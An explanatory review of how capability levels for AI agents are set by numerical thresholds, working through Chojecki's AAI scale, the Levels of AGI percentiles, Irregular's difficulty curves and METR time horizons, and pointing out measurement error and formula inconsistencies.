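# Capability levels for AI agents set by numerical thresholds: reproducible placement and the tracking of progress

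## Scores, thresholds, gates and levels

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, filling in forms and calling other programs. Researchers, companies and policymakers want to know how capable a given agent is, so several groups have proposed scales with a handful of ordered levels, from simple automation to general or superhuman intelligence. Most of these scales describe each level in words, but a few recent ones use numbers. An assessor tests the agent and compares the results with published figures to determine its level.

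### One agent, one hundred tasks

Suppose an agent solves 52 of 100 tasks, and the next level requires 50%. The agent's *score* is 52%, a number computed from its results on a set of tasks. The *threshold*, which testing specialists call a cut score, is 50%. The *gate* is the full condition for entering the level. Here it is a single threshold, but a gate can combine several thresholds or add other checks, such as whether the agent still works after a website changes its layout. The *level* is the category an agent enters by passing the gate, and the *placement* is the assignment of this agent to that level.

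The *battery* consists of the tasks, the scoring rules and the testing conditions (time limits, permitted tools, number of attempts). Changing any of these may turn a score of 52 into 45 or 60.

A placement belongs to an agent in one stated configuration. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the word "agent" has no standard definition, so two teams can use it for systems with quite different abilities. The surrounding software matters as much as the model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system, tools included, and they accept the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.)

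If the assessment is repeated, the agent may solve 49 tasks, or 55. Language models usually produce their output partly at random, and one early mistake can make the agent fail a long task. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at the same task can give very different results. The *true score* is the average the agent would get over endless repetitions of the same assessment procedure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score.

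The standard error of an agent's score depends on what "the same procedure" means. If every assessment draws 100 fresh tasks from a large pool and the outcomes are independent, the standard error for an agent with a true score of 52% is about √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the 100 tasks stay fixed, the standard error is smaller because only the variation between runs remains. For example, if the agent always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves 36, and solves each of the other 24 half the time, its true score is still 52%, but the standard error is about 2.4 points. In both cases, the agent has cleared the threshold by less than one standard error.

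### Ladders in words, in percentiles and in numbers

Levels defined in words are easy to explain. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three, from "embryonic" systems that match or beat people on particular benchmark tasks to an "ultimate" AGI that can pursue even a vague goal by developing itself without human help. The paper acknowledges that these definitions might be "high-level and abstract". If two assessors disagree about whether a system belongs at the middle level, they have no score to calculate that could settle it.

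Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a more detailed verbal scale in use at the oil company ExxonMobil. It sorts agents from C1 to C5, with job titles as a guide. A C3 agent is a "junior operator" that completes tasks people define, and a C4 agent is a "senior operator" that plans its own way to a goal. They rated one of their own systems C3 "with emerging characteristics of C4", but another assessor might well have rated it C4. They define the levels in words because levels that depend on specific benchmarks risk becoming obsolete or misleading as techniques change, while descriptions of observable behaviour should last longer.

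The best-known set of levels is defined partly in words and partly in numbers. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it performs that well). For the middle levels, they measure performance in percentiles, the share of a comparison group that the system at least matches.

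| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
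| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

Level 0, below these, is for software without AI. "Skilled" means that the comparison group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so an agent that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so placed them at Level 1 overall. They called their assignments approximate.

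Ladders with numerical gates go the rest of the way. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) contains a compact formal version. Sort the batteries into families *f*, such as web tasks or programming tasks. Let *F_f*(π) be the score of agent π in family *f*, taken as its worst result over all the batteries in that family. Fix in advance a threshold θ_{f,ℓ} for every family and every level ℓ. The agent satisfies level ℓ when

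*F_f*(π) ≥ θ_{f,ℓ} for each family *f*,

subject also to limits on how far its performance may drop when someone perturbs the battery. Its placement is the highest level it satisfies. With one family, one battery and a threshold of 0.50, this is the agent with 52 solved tasks. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, works the same idea out on ten axes of capability, with the complaint that popular ladders typically lack operational gates and any treatment of measurement error.

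### Why a percentile is not yet a test

"At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults" is a much less exact threshold than "at least 50 tasks out of 100", although the two sound equally exact.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) grades prominent definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria. The Levels of AGI framework received a high grade for making breadth part of the definition and another for being explicit about autonomy. It received partial grades for its comparison group and for operationalizability, which is whether competent parties could turn the definition into a test and agree on its outcome. A definition is partial on operationalizability when a procedure exists but an unsettled boundary, data requirement or aggregation rule could change the verdict. A rival definition, which requires an AI system to match a well-educated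 adult across a set of adapted psychological tests, received high grades for both comparison group and operationalizability because it uses existing standardised tests and population norms.

One person assigned these grades, and no second rater has checked them yet. Aguilera Briones also gives one slightly inaccurate reason, that the mapping from percentiles to levels is open. The table above fixes that mapping, and the open step is the earlier one, from an agent's results to a percentile. Still, the main verdict is hard to dispute, since Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and write that unambiguous classification will have to wait for a standardised one.

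Finding a percentile for the agent that solved 52 tasks requires giving the same tasks to people, under the same instructions and with the same tools. The agent is Competent at these tasks if the median participant solves 45, but not if the median participant solves 60. The rating therefore depends on whom the assessor recruits, and even closely related teams choose differently. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Levels of AGI, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would include many people who cannot program, so on programming tasks an agent could comfortably beat the sample's median while scoring below the median programmer.

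Morris and colleagues also require a system to reach the target percentile on "most" tasks, but they do not fix a percentage. In one passage they accept a majority of the tasks in a future benchmark as good enough for practical purposes. In the same discussion they expect the percentage to be very high, though probably short of 100%. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 60% of tasks is Competent AGI on the first reading but not on the second.

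The thresholds for the upper levels are even harder to estimate. With 200 people in the sample, the best two or three results determine the 99th percentile. Level 5 requires a system to beat everyone, and Burnell and colleagues note of a similar test that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

Whoever sets a numerical gate closes these gaps by choosing the tasks, the conditions and the number. An assessor can then apply the gate without recruiting human volunteers. This doesn't show that the choices were good, since an assessor can apply a 50% gate even if nobody can explain why it isn't 45%.

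### What an agent can do and what it may do

Many scales use the word "level" to mean how much an agent may do without asking, rather than how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that Feng, McDonald and Zhang published through the Knight Institute at Columbia University, defines five such levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can give an agent with excellent test results low autonomy by making it consult the user before every action, or let a weak agent run unattended on simple, well-defined work.

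Zheng and colleagues give two working examples. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5, and a system's capability level limits how much autonomy it may have. Their first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4, which would permit A4, but they run it at A3, under human supervision, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt downstream data. The second system, rated C3, answers engineers' questions about oil wells. The company runs it at A2, where it may only advise, because equipment of the wrong size cannot be removed once it is in the ground. Moving the first system down to A2 would not change its capability.

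Morris and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that greater capability "unlocks" forms of autonomy without determining which one people choose. The safety levels of AI developers such as Anthropic differ from levels of capability or autonomy because they tie dangerous capabilities to protective measures. In practice, capability and autonomy are easy to confuse. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* describes the lowest level of its scale as systems that require human oversight on every step. This could mean that the agent fails without oversight or that its operator always supervises it, and only the first is about capability. When a battery counts how long an agent works without interruption, testers have to switch off any approval steps its developer has built in, or the battery will measure the developer's caution.

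### The two claims

Chojecki lists "concrete thresholds enabling reproducible placement and progress tracking" among the contributions of his scale. That phrase contains two claims, and one can be false even if the other is true.

Reproducible placement means that different assessors, independently applying the published rules, assign the same level to the same agent in the same configuration. The best evidence for it would be several teams placing a range of agents this way, some of them close to a threshold, and nearly always agreeing. Teams may disagree because the rules leave something open, such as a time limit or the handling of a crashed run, and they settle it differently. Clearer rules can fix that. Teams may also do everything alike and still assign different levels because their scores, say 52% and 49%, fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Fixing that takes more testing or a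 different way of treating close results, not clearer rules.

Agreement can also be high because almost every case falls on the same side of a gate. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents that also uses gates, reports how far three judges agreed when they rated software repositories. On whether a repository documents the agent's purpose, the judges agreed perfectly about the gate, but none of them had put any repository below it, so the result doesn't show whether they would agree on which repositories fail. On a finer measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the same ratings scored 0.69, with an uncertainty interval from −0.02 to 1.00. On another item, 75 of 76 ratings were identical, but the measure was 0.00 because the ratings hardly varied. Tests of reproducibility therefore need agents on both sides of the gate, including some near it.

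Assessors can also agree on the wrong level. If the tasks have leaked into an agent's training data, every assessor will get the same inflated score and place the agent at the same wrong level. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private tasks that developers have never seen.

Levels track progress if agents move up when their true scores have risen by a meaningful amount and stay put when they have not, and if Level 3 means the same this year as it did two years ago. Placements over several years that match other measurements of the same agents would be evidence that levels track progress. Promotions caused by luck, a revised battery or a new configuration of an old model would be evidence against it, as would long periods in which scores rise but levels don't change. For example, with gates at 50% and 90%, an agent that improves from 52% to 88% stays at the same level, while one that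 improves from 49% to 51% moves up.

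## A scale with numerical gates, worked through

The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale, which Chojecki published in November 2025, has five main levels. AAI-0 is automation that repeats a fixed script, AAI-1 is an agent built on a language model, AAI-2 is self-improving AI, AAI-3 is "Baby AGI" and AAI-4 is full AGI. "Kardashev-style", in the paper's title, refers to an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. To place an agent, an assessor runs it on a battery of tests, scores the results on ten axes, measures whether the agent improves itself, puts it through two longer checks, and compares all the findings with the scale's numerical gates.

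### From task results to axis scores

The assessor uses the log of each run to record the quality of the result (between 0 and 1), the number of actions the agent took without interruption, the depth of the plan it carried out, and the money it spent. A run counts as a success if the result meets the task's target quality. Some runs include drift, meaning deliberate changes to the environment such as a renamed field or a reordered web page.

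Each axis has a formula that turns these results into a raw statistic. For autonomy, the assessor divides the number of uninterrupted actions in each task by a cap, counts anything above 1 as 1, and averages over the tasks. With a cap of 50, three tasks with 100, 50 and 20 actions give 1, 1 and 0.4, so the raw statistic is 0.80. The cap keeps one very long run from dominating the average. Oddly, an agent that finishes a task in 10 actions scores 0.2, while a less efficient agent that needs 50 scores 1. The formula also doesn't take into account whether the agent succeeds at the task.

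Generality is itself calculated using thresholds. The assessor sorts the tasks into families and counts a family as covered if the average quality of its tasks reaches that family's threshold. If six of ten families are covered, the raw statistic is 0.6. A family may contain as few as five tasks, so a better result on one task can sometimes make the family count as covered and add 0.1 to the raw statistic.

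Self-revision is the most elaborate axis. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new search index. Its retrieval precision on held-out tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while that of a frozen copy of the old system rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. The credited gain is (0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04. The assessor multiplies this gain by the share of the work the agent did itself, here 0.9, to get 0.036, then divides by a scaling constant, here 0.10, to get 0.36.

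When there are several revisions, the formula adds up the gains and counts any harmful revision as zero. Measurement noise can therefore produce a positive total even if the revisions do nothing, because only the errors that make a revision look helpful affect the total. To guard against this, the assessor must undo the revision and check whether the gain disappears.

| Axis | Raw statistic | Default weight |
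|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Uninterrupted actions per task, up to a cap | 1 |
| Generality | Share of task families covered | 1 |
| Planning | Depth of completed plans, relative to a target depth | 1 |
| Memory | Average of two numbers: how well performance lasts over days, and the share of logged facts retrieved | 1 |
| Tool economy | Geometric mean of the share of required tool types used, success under drift, and a credit for variety | 1 |
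| Self-revision | Gains from changes the agent made to itself | 1.5 |
| Sociality | Improvement from letting several agents cooperate, less a deduction for deadlock and chatter | 1 |
| Embodiment | Geometric mean of a robot's reliability, safety, and agreement between simulation and reality | 0.5 |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the agent's stated probabilities, relative to a reference predictor | 1 |
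| Economic throughput | Tasks per hour at target quality, divided by cost per hour | 1 |

Two of these formulas measure something other than their names suggest. The hours cancel in the formula for economic throughput, leaving tasks per dollar, so a slow, cheap agent can score the same as a fast, expensive one. Sociality is the fraction of the remaining possible improvement that an agent achieves through cooperation. An agent that already does every task perfectly alone has no room to improve, so its raw sociality is 0. It therefore cannot reach AAI-2, which requires a sociality score of at least 0.20.

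The assessor then rescales each raw statistic *r* between two *anchors*, a low reference result *L* that becomes 0 and a high one *U* that becomes 1:

*x* = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

If an agent's raw planning statistic is 0.60 and the anchors are 0.40 and 0.90, its planning score is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

### The composite

The AAI-Index, the scale's composite, is a weighted geometric mean of the axis scores. With *w_x* for the weight of axis *x* and *W* for the sum of the weights,

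*C* = (∏ *x*^{*w_x*})^{1/*W*}.

A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when scores are uneven. On two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. A zero on any axis makes the composite zero, which Chojecki lists as an advantage because no strength can then hide the complete absence of another ability.

For agents without a body, the weight of embodiment drops from 0.5 to 0, and the weights of planning, memory and tool economy rise by 0.25 each, to 1.25. The stated reason is that embodiment's 0.5 is split equally among these three, but the increases add up to 0.75.

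None of the default gates for AAI-0 to AAI-4 sets a minimum for the composite, but it still affects placement because the measure of self-improvement and one of the two longer checks use it.

### Self-improvement, maintenance and expansion

The self-improvement coefficient, written κ (kappa), is the gain in the composite per unit of resources. Between two measurements it is

κ = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁),

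where *R* is the total cost so far of computing time, paid services and operators' time, all converted into one unit. If the composite rises from 0.43 to 0.45 while the agent uses 4 units, κ is 0.005. The assessor chooses the unit, so a κ of 0.005 per dollar and a κ of 0.005 per thousand dollars describe very different agents. With more than two measurements, the assessor fits a slope by one of several permitted methods.

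The higher gates compare κ with a required rate, κ*, one task family at a time. It is unclear how to do this, because the composite includes generality, the share of families covered, which can only be 0 or 1 for a single family. If the family isn't covered, the composite is zero whatever else the agent achieves.

The maintenance check tests whether an agent keeps performing well when its surroundings change. For AAI-2, it must keep at least 80% of its original composite through seven days of controlled drift, without human repairs. The expansion check tests whether the agent can add to its own abilities. It must find, install and use at least one new kind of tool, and improve significantly on tasks that need it. The improvement must disappear when the assessor disables the tool.

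### The gates and the assignment procedure

The gates for AAI-0 and AAI-1 appear only in the paper's text. From AAI-2 upwards, a table lists axis thresholds, and the text adds conditions.

- AAI-0 requires autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, almost no planning, at most one tool and zero self-revision. The agent also has to fail under minor drift.
- AAI-1 requires autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks, planning of at least 0.3, and at least three tools with 60% success under mild changes. Self-revision must be zero, and the gate includes the words "no closure", closure being Chojecki's term for passing the maintenance or expansion check.
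- AAI-2 requires κ above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain, self-revision with a record that others can audit, and the maintenance check.
- AAI-3 requires κ of at least κ* in several domains, memory that lasts through a project of 30 days or more, and the expansion check.
- AAI-4 requires parity with human professionals in all task families, a sustained κ of at least κ* across domains, both checks, and finished work at a cost that competes with expert teams.

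Chojecki sets out the assignment itself in six steps:

1. Compute the composite.
2. Check the gates of each level, starting from AAI-4 and working down.
3. Verify the maintenance and expansion checks.
4. Confirm that κ is statistically significant and has lasted long enough.
5. Return the highest level whose gates and audits all pass.
6. Issue a signed report with the axis scores, logs, changes, random seeds and uncertainty intervals.

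There is also an AAI-5, for superintelligence, with gates of its own, and an optional continuous score for tracking movement within a level.

### Four invented agents

Chojecki simulated four types of agent to show what a report might look like. The numbers are synthetic, and he makes no claim about any existing system. The RPA Bot (for robotic process automation) follows a fixed script, and the Agentic LLM is a language model with tools. The Self-Improving agent also tunes itself on its own logs, and the Orchestrator adds a planner, workers and a critic. The simulation omits embodiment scores, which are optional at every level.

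| Axis | AAI-2 threshold | AAI-3 threshold | AAI-4 threshold | RPA Bot | Agentic LLM | Self-Improving | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
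| Tool economy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Sociality | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| World-model fidelity | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Economic throughput | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| κ | above 0 | κ* | κ* | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
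| Composite as printed | none | none | none | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Composite recalculated from the formula | none | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The RPA Bot belongs at AAI-0 if it uses no more than one tool and breaks under minor drift, but neither can be determined from the simulated scores. The Agentic LLM meets AAI-1's conditions on autonomy, planning and self-revision. It is unclear whether it meets the tool condition, which requires three tools with 60% success, because its tool-economy score of 0.59 can't be converted into either number.

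Self-Improving reaches AAI-2 because it cleared every axis threshold for that level, kept κ above zero for nine days, and retained 86% of its composite through a week of drift. Memory and world-model fidelity passed by only 0.01.

The Orchestrator meets only one of the nine thresholds for AAI-3, the one for tool economy. Autonomy and self-revision each fall short by 0.02, and economic throughput falls short by 0.12. Chojecki describes the agent as approaching AAI-3 because of its κ in two task families and a successful expansion check. Its axis scores would satisfy AAI-2, but the account of the simulation doesn't include a maintenance check for the Orchestrator or how many days its κ lasted, so even placing it at AAI-2 is an assumption.

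The procedure doesn't specify whether the axis scores should come from before or after the week of drift, and the choice could change Self-Improving's level. If its composite fell to 86% because every axis score fell by 14%, memory would stand at 0.44 and world-model fidelity at 0.52, and six of the nine scores would be below their AAI-2 thresholds. The agent would still pass the maintenance check, but without the scores that qualified it for the level.

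### A composite that doesn't follow from its formula

Two of the four invented agents have a zero on at least one axis, so their composites should be zero, but the printed values are 0.13 for the RPA Bot and 0.40 for the Agentic LLM. The printed values for the other two are also too high. With the default weights, the formula gives 0.43 for Self-Improving instead of 0.47, and 0.54 for the Orchestrator instead of 0.59. The software weights raise these only to 0.44 and 0.55.

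Averaging over the simulation's 100 artificial runs can't explain the gap, because the average of the geometric means from each run is never higher than the geometric mean of the average scores. An unweighted arithmetic mean of the nine scores reproduces two of the printed values, 0.40 and 0.47, but gives 0.23 for the RPA Bot and 0.57 for the Orchestrator.

*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025), which came out a week after the scale, attributes a different rule to it, in which every axis score has a small positive floor, ε, so that no score can be zero. The original rescaling formula lets scores fall to 0. Adding a floor doesn't reproduce the printed composites, because the RPA Bot would need a floor of about 0.05 to get its 0.13, while the Agentic LLM would need one of about 0.25 to reach 0.40.

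The floor ε also affects the follow-up paper's main practical claim. Chojecki argues that good results on a sufficiently dense sample of batteries can certify an agent across the whole range of similar batteries, provided the composite changes only gradually from one battery to the next. The limit on how fast the composite can change is proportional to 1/ε, so a floor of 0.01 makes the guarantee ten times weaker than a floor of 0.1. Chojecki gives no value for ε. He also describes certification as meeting an "AGI threshold" on the composite, but the scale's default gates include no such threshold.

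If the composite is calculated with its original formula, the zeros distort κ too. The Agentic LLM's composite stays at zero as long as its self-revision score is zero, however much its planning or memory improves. If one small revision then raises that score to 0.01, the composite jumps from 0 to 0.23. Self-Improving, at its κ of 0.007, would need about 33 units of resources to gain that much. The measured rate of improvement for an agent close to AAI-2 may therefore come almost entirely from this one jump.

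### Agents that fit no level

If the Agentic LLM's self-revision score rose from 0 to 0.10 and nothing else changed, it would no longer qualify for AAI-1, which requires a score of zero. It would not qualify for AAI-2 because its planning, memory, sociality, world-model fidelity and economic throughput are all below the thresholds, and its planning score is too high for AAI-0. The procedure is supposed to assign a level from 0 to 4, but this agent would not fit any of them.

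Greater reliability can have the same effect. An agent that never modifies itself but keeps 80% of its composite score through a week of drift passes the maintenance check. Passing conflicts with AAI-1's "no closure" condition, and the agent can't enter AAI-2 without self-revision. At the bottom of the scale, a scripted bot with an autonomy score of 0.90 is too weak for AAI-0 and doesn't plan well enough for AAI-1.

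A more generous reader could treat "zero self-revision" and "no closure" as descriptions of a typical AAI-1 agent rather than as requirements. The formal definition in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* supports this reading because it sets only minimum thresholds, which an agent cannot fail by improving. But Chojecki introduces the levels as "hard gates with numeric conditions", and an assessor who applies every condition strictly will leave some agents unplaced. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree even with identical scores. Dropping the upper limits would remove most of these cases, though the bot with 0.90 would still need a lower entry requirement or a level of its own.

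### Conditions with more than one reading

For AAI-4, the text requires parity with human professionals in all task families, while the table requires a generality score of 0.90. With ten families, thresholds set at professional level, and anchors of 0 and 1, an agent that reaches parity in nine families scores 0.90, which meets the table's requirement but not the text's. AAI-5 has a similar conflict, since it requires a superhuman margin in 95% of families and also in every family. Chojecki notes that the stricter condition makes the 95% redundant and says he keeps it "as a reminder", yet he treats 95% as enough in his proof that an AAI-3 agent will eventually reach AAI-5.

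AAI-2 and AAI-4 include the maintenance check, but the text for AAI-3 mentions only expansion. Since the procedure starts at the top and takes the first level that passes, an agent could fail the maintenance check and still be placed at AAI-3. If every level implicitly includes the requirements of the levels below it, then AAI-1's requirement of zero self-revision would rule out all the higher levels.

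Chojecki asks for an interval for every axis, obtained by recalculating the score on many random resamples of the tasks and seeds, but he doesn't state whether an axis passes on its estimate or on the lower end of its interval. If Self-Improving's memory score of 0.51 had an interval from 0.47 to 0.55, it would meet the threshold of 0.50 on its estimate but miss it on the lower end. The simulation includes intervals for κ (0.004 to 0.010 for Self-Improving) but none for the axis scores, and the procedure requires a significance check only for κ.

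The paper defines the anchors in two ways. In the main definition, the low anchor is a well-tuned agent built on a single language model, and the high anchor is an expert team or the ceiling of a difficult test. A later part of the paper, which links the scale to psychological tests of human abilities, uses a non-expert agent as the low anchor and a typical well-educated adult as the high anchor. The choice can change an agent's placement. The agent with a raw planning statistic of 0.60 scored 0.40 with anchors of 0.40 and 0.90, too low for AAI-2. With anchors of 0.30 and 0.70, it scores 0.75, enough for AAI-3. The choice also changes what AAI-4 means, because a score of 0.90 is close to an expert team in the first version and slightly below a typical well-educated adult in the second.

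The main version also conflicts with the lowest gates. Chojecki allows a scripted bot to serve as the low anchor for autonomy, and such a bot would score 0 by definition. But AAI-0, the level meant for scripted bots, requires an autonomy score of 0.95.

The part on human abilities proposes further gates for promotion to AAI-2 and AAI-3 that appear in neither the threshold table nor the six steps. One requires at least 85% of the items an agent retrieves to be verified as correct. Another allows a hallucination rate of at most 5%, where the hallucination rate is 100% minus the share of verified items. The second gate therefore requires at least 95% verified items, which makes the first redundant. There are also minimum scores for working memory and delayed recall, for which none of the four invented agents has results. Self-Improving is at AAI-2 only if an assessor leaves out the extra gates.

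Sixteen days after the original, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* kept the scale's level numbers but redefined the levels. AAI-2 went from "self-improving AI" to broadly capable assistants with moderate autonomy and short memory. A positive κ, previously an entry condition for AAI-2, became the defining feature of AAI-4. The definition of κ also changed, from improvement per unit of resources to improvement per unit of time. Two agents that each gain 0.007 per unit of resources have the same κ under the first definition. If one spends ten units a day and the other spends one, the faster spender's κ is ten times as high under the second definition. A placement such as "AAI-2" therefore needs the version of the scale beside it.

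### What an assessor would have to supply

No one can run the procedure from the published text alone, because it doesn't include the test battery. Chojecki describes six suites of tasks under the name OWA-Bench, for Open-World Agency. In one, an agent has to find and combine unfamiliar online services. In another, it has to complete a web task while the site keeps changing, and in a third, it has thirty days to build and maintain a small software product. The remaining three cover teamwork, self-revision and, optionally, robots. Chojecki sets out goals, inputs and forbidden shortcuts for the suites but leaves the actual tasks to future papers.

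Chojecki also leaves many numbers unspecified. An assessor would need values for both anchors on each axis, the quality threshold of each task family, the cap on actions, the target depth of plans and the required improvement rate κ*. He explains how to choose several of these and expects assessors to publish them before testing. The thresholds he does publish are defaults, which particular fields may tighten over time. His version for robots doubles the AAI-2 maintenance period to fourteen days and makes a minimum embodiment score compulsory.

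He calls the paper "specification-first" and writes that it "deliberately releases no code, seeds, generators, drift calendars, or scoring harnesses". Instead, he provides a checklist for assessors that includes anchors with human reference results, the exact items and scoring of the human-ability tests, thresholds and promotion criteria, weights, and plans for checking what causes an improvement. A rule for close results could go under "promotion criteria", although the checklist doesn't explicitly include one.

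The procedure's safeguards require scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, robustness tests that sample the full intended range of drift, and resource accounting that stays fixed for the whole assessment period. Assessors deposit seeds, logs and system snapshots so that others can rerun the work. They keep some kinds of drift hidden from developers and compare teams with single agents on the same budget. They also freeze each version of the battery and measure a new baseline when they change versions. Random audits check for undisclosed human help.

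With all of this in place, a second team could repeat the first team's assessment and check its arithmetic. A team that started from the paper and filled in the missing details independently would build a different battery with different anchors, so its AAI-2 might not match anyone else's.

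## Where the threshold numbers come from

An agent needs a planning score of at least 0.50 to enter AAI-2 and at least 0.70 to enter AAI-3. A scale's designer can set such thresholds by personal judgement, by measuring how well people do, or by working out what ability would make a particular harm feasible. Another approach is to fix a success rate and find out how difficult tasks can become before an agent drops below it.

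### Judgement, human results and threat models

The quickest way to set a threshold is by judgement. The author describes a level in words, imagines how an agent at that level would perform, and writes down a score. Chojecki's axis thresholds seem to have been chosen this way. From AAI-2 to AAI-4, each is a multiple of 0.05, except the condition that self-revision be above zero. A round number isn't necessarily a bad choice, but another author with the same level in mind could have written 0.65 instead of 0.70.

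A threshold based on human performance is the median or another percentile of the scores of people who took the battery, as in Levels of AGI, so it has sampling error. Suppose 30 people take the battery and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their median is about 3.4 points, and that of their 90th percentile is about 4.7. If this group's median is 45%, another 30 people from the same population could easily have a median of 41% or 49%.

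To build a threat model, analysts start from a harm, list the routes by which someone could cause it, break each route into steps, and estimate the ability each step requires. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gives each route its own set of minimum capability levels. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one set. Irregular's example is a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to this threat, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic skill in exploiting software flaws and moving from one compromised computer to the next.

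Suppose one route needs level 6 in exploitation and level 4 in movement through the network, while another needs level 8 in deceptive email and level 4 in movement. A model at level 7 in exploitation, 4 in movement and 2 in email can take the first route. A model at levels 5, 4 and 7 can take neither, though its total is higher. These thresholds have a clear purpose, unlike a bare 0.70. But someone still has to estimate what each step requires, and Irregular leaves the threat models to later work and to the organisations that face the threats.

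### Reading a level off a difficulty curve

Irregular has a separate method for obtaining the capability levels that are compared with those minimums:

1. Sort the tasks by difficulty, with a different set of tasks at each difficulty level.
2. Run every task several times and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty.
3. Plot success against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle zone and ends near zero.
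4. Fix a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and read off the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

Irregular admits that this discards information about the shape of the curve, but argues that people with a decision to make often need a single number. Here are two invented agents:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of agent A | 100% | 96% | 84% | 66% | 46% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
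| Success of agent B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 60% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

With straight lines between the points, agent A's curve crosses 10% at a difficulty of 7.3, 50% at 4.8 and 80% at 3.2. Rounded down, the same results put A at level 7, 4 or 3, depending on the chosen rate, and agent B at level 6, 5 or 4. A is therefore rated more capable than B at 10%, but less capable at 50% or 80%.

The right success rate for a threshold depends on the consequences of failure. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular notes that if a model can carry out a cyberattack even rarely, the only remaining barrier may be the price of trying again. It proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If 100 runs cost $5 each and 10 succeed, each success costs $50, which would deter few attackers. A 10% threshold makes sense here, provided failed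 attempts don't alert the victim. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, even 80% would be far too low.

The result also depends on the difficulty scale and on how bumpy curves are handled. *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes Irregular's scoring system for cybersecurity challenges, warns that the system is a framework for judgement and "not an objective score". If its users rate a set of challenges 7 instead of 6, every agent whose curve crosses the threshold there moves up. If an agent succeeds on 12% of tasks at difficulty 5, 8% at 6 and 11% at 7, its bumpy curve drops below 10% twice, and Irregular doesn't specify which crossing counts.

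### One model, two time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the same idea but measures difficulty by time. It pays people to do the tasks and, according to a review of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, takes the geometric mean of the successful participants' times as the length of each task. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success is the model's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

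Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had very different time horizons at 50% and 80% success. METR's announcement, reposted as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The model would easily have met a one-hour threshold at 50% but missed it at 80%. The 50% figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but even the lower end is four times the 80% horizon.

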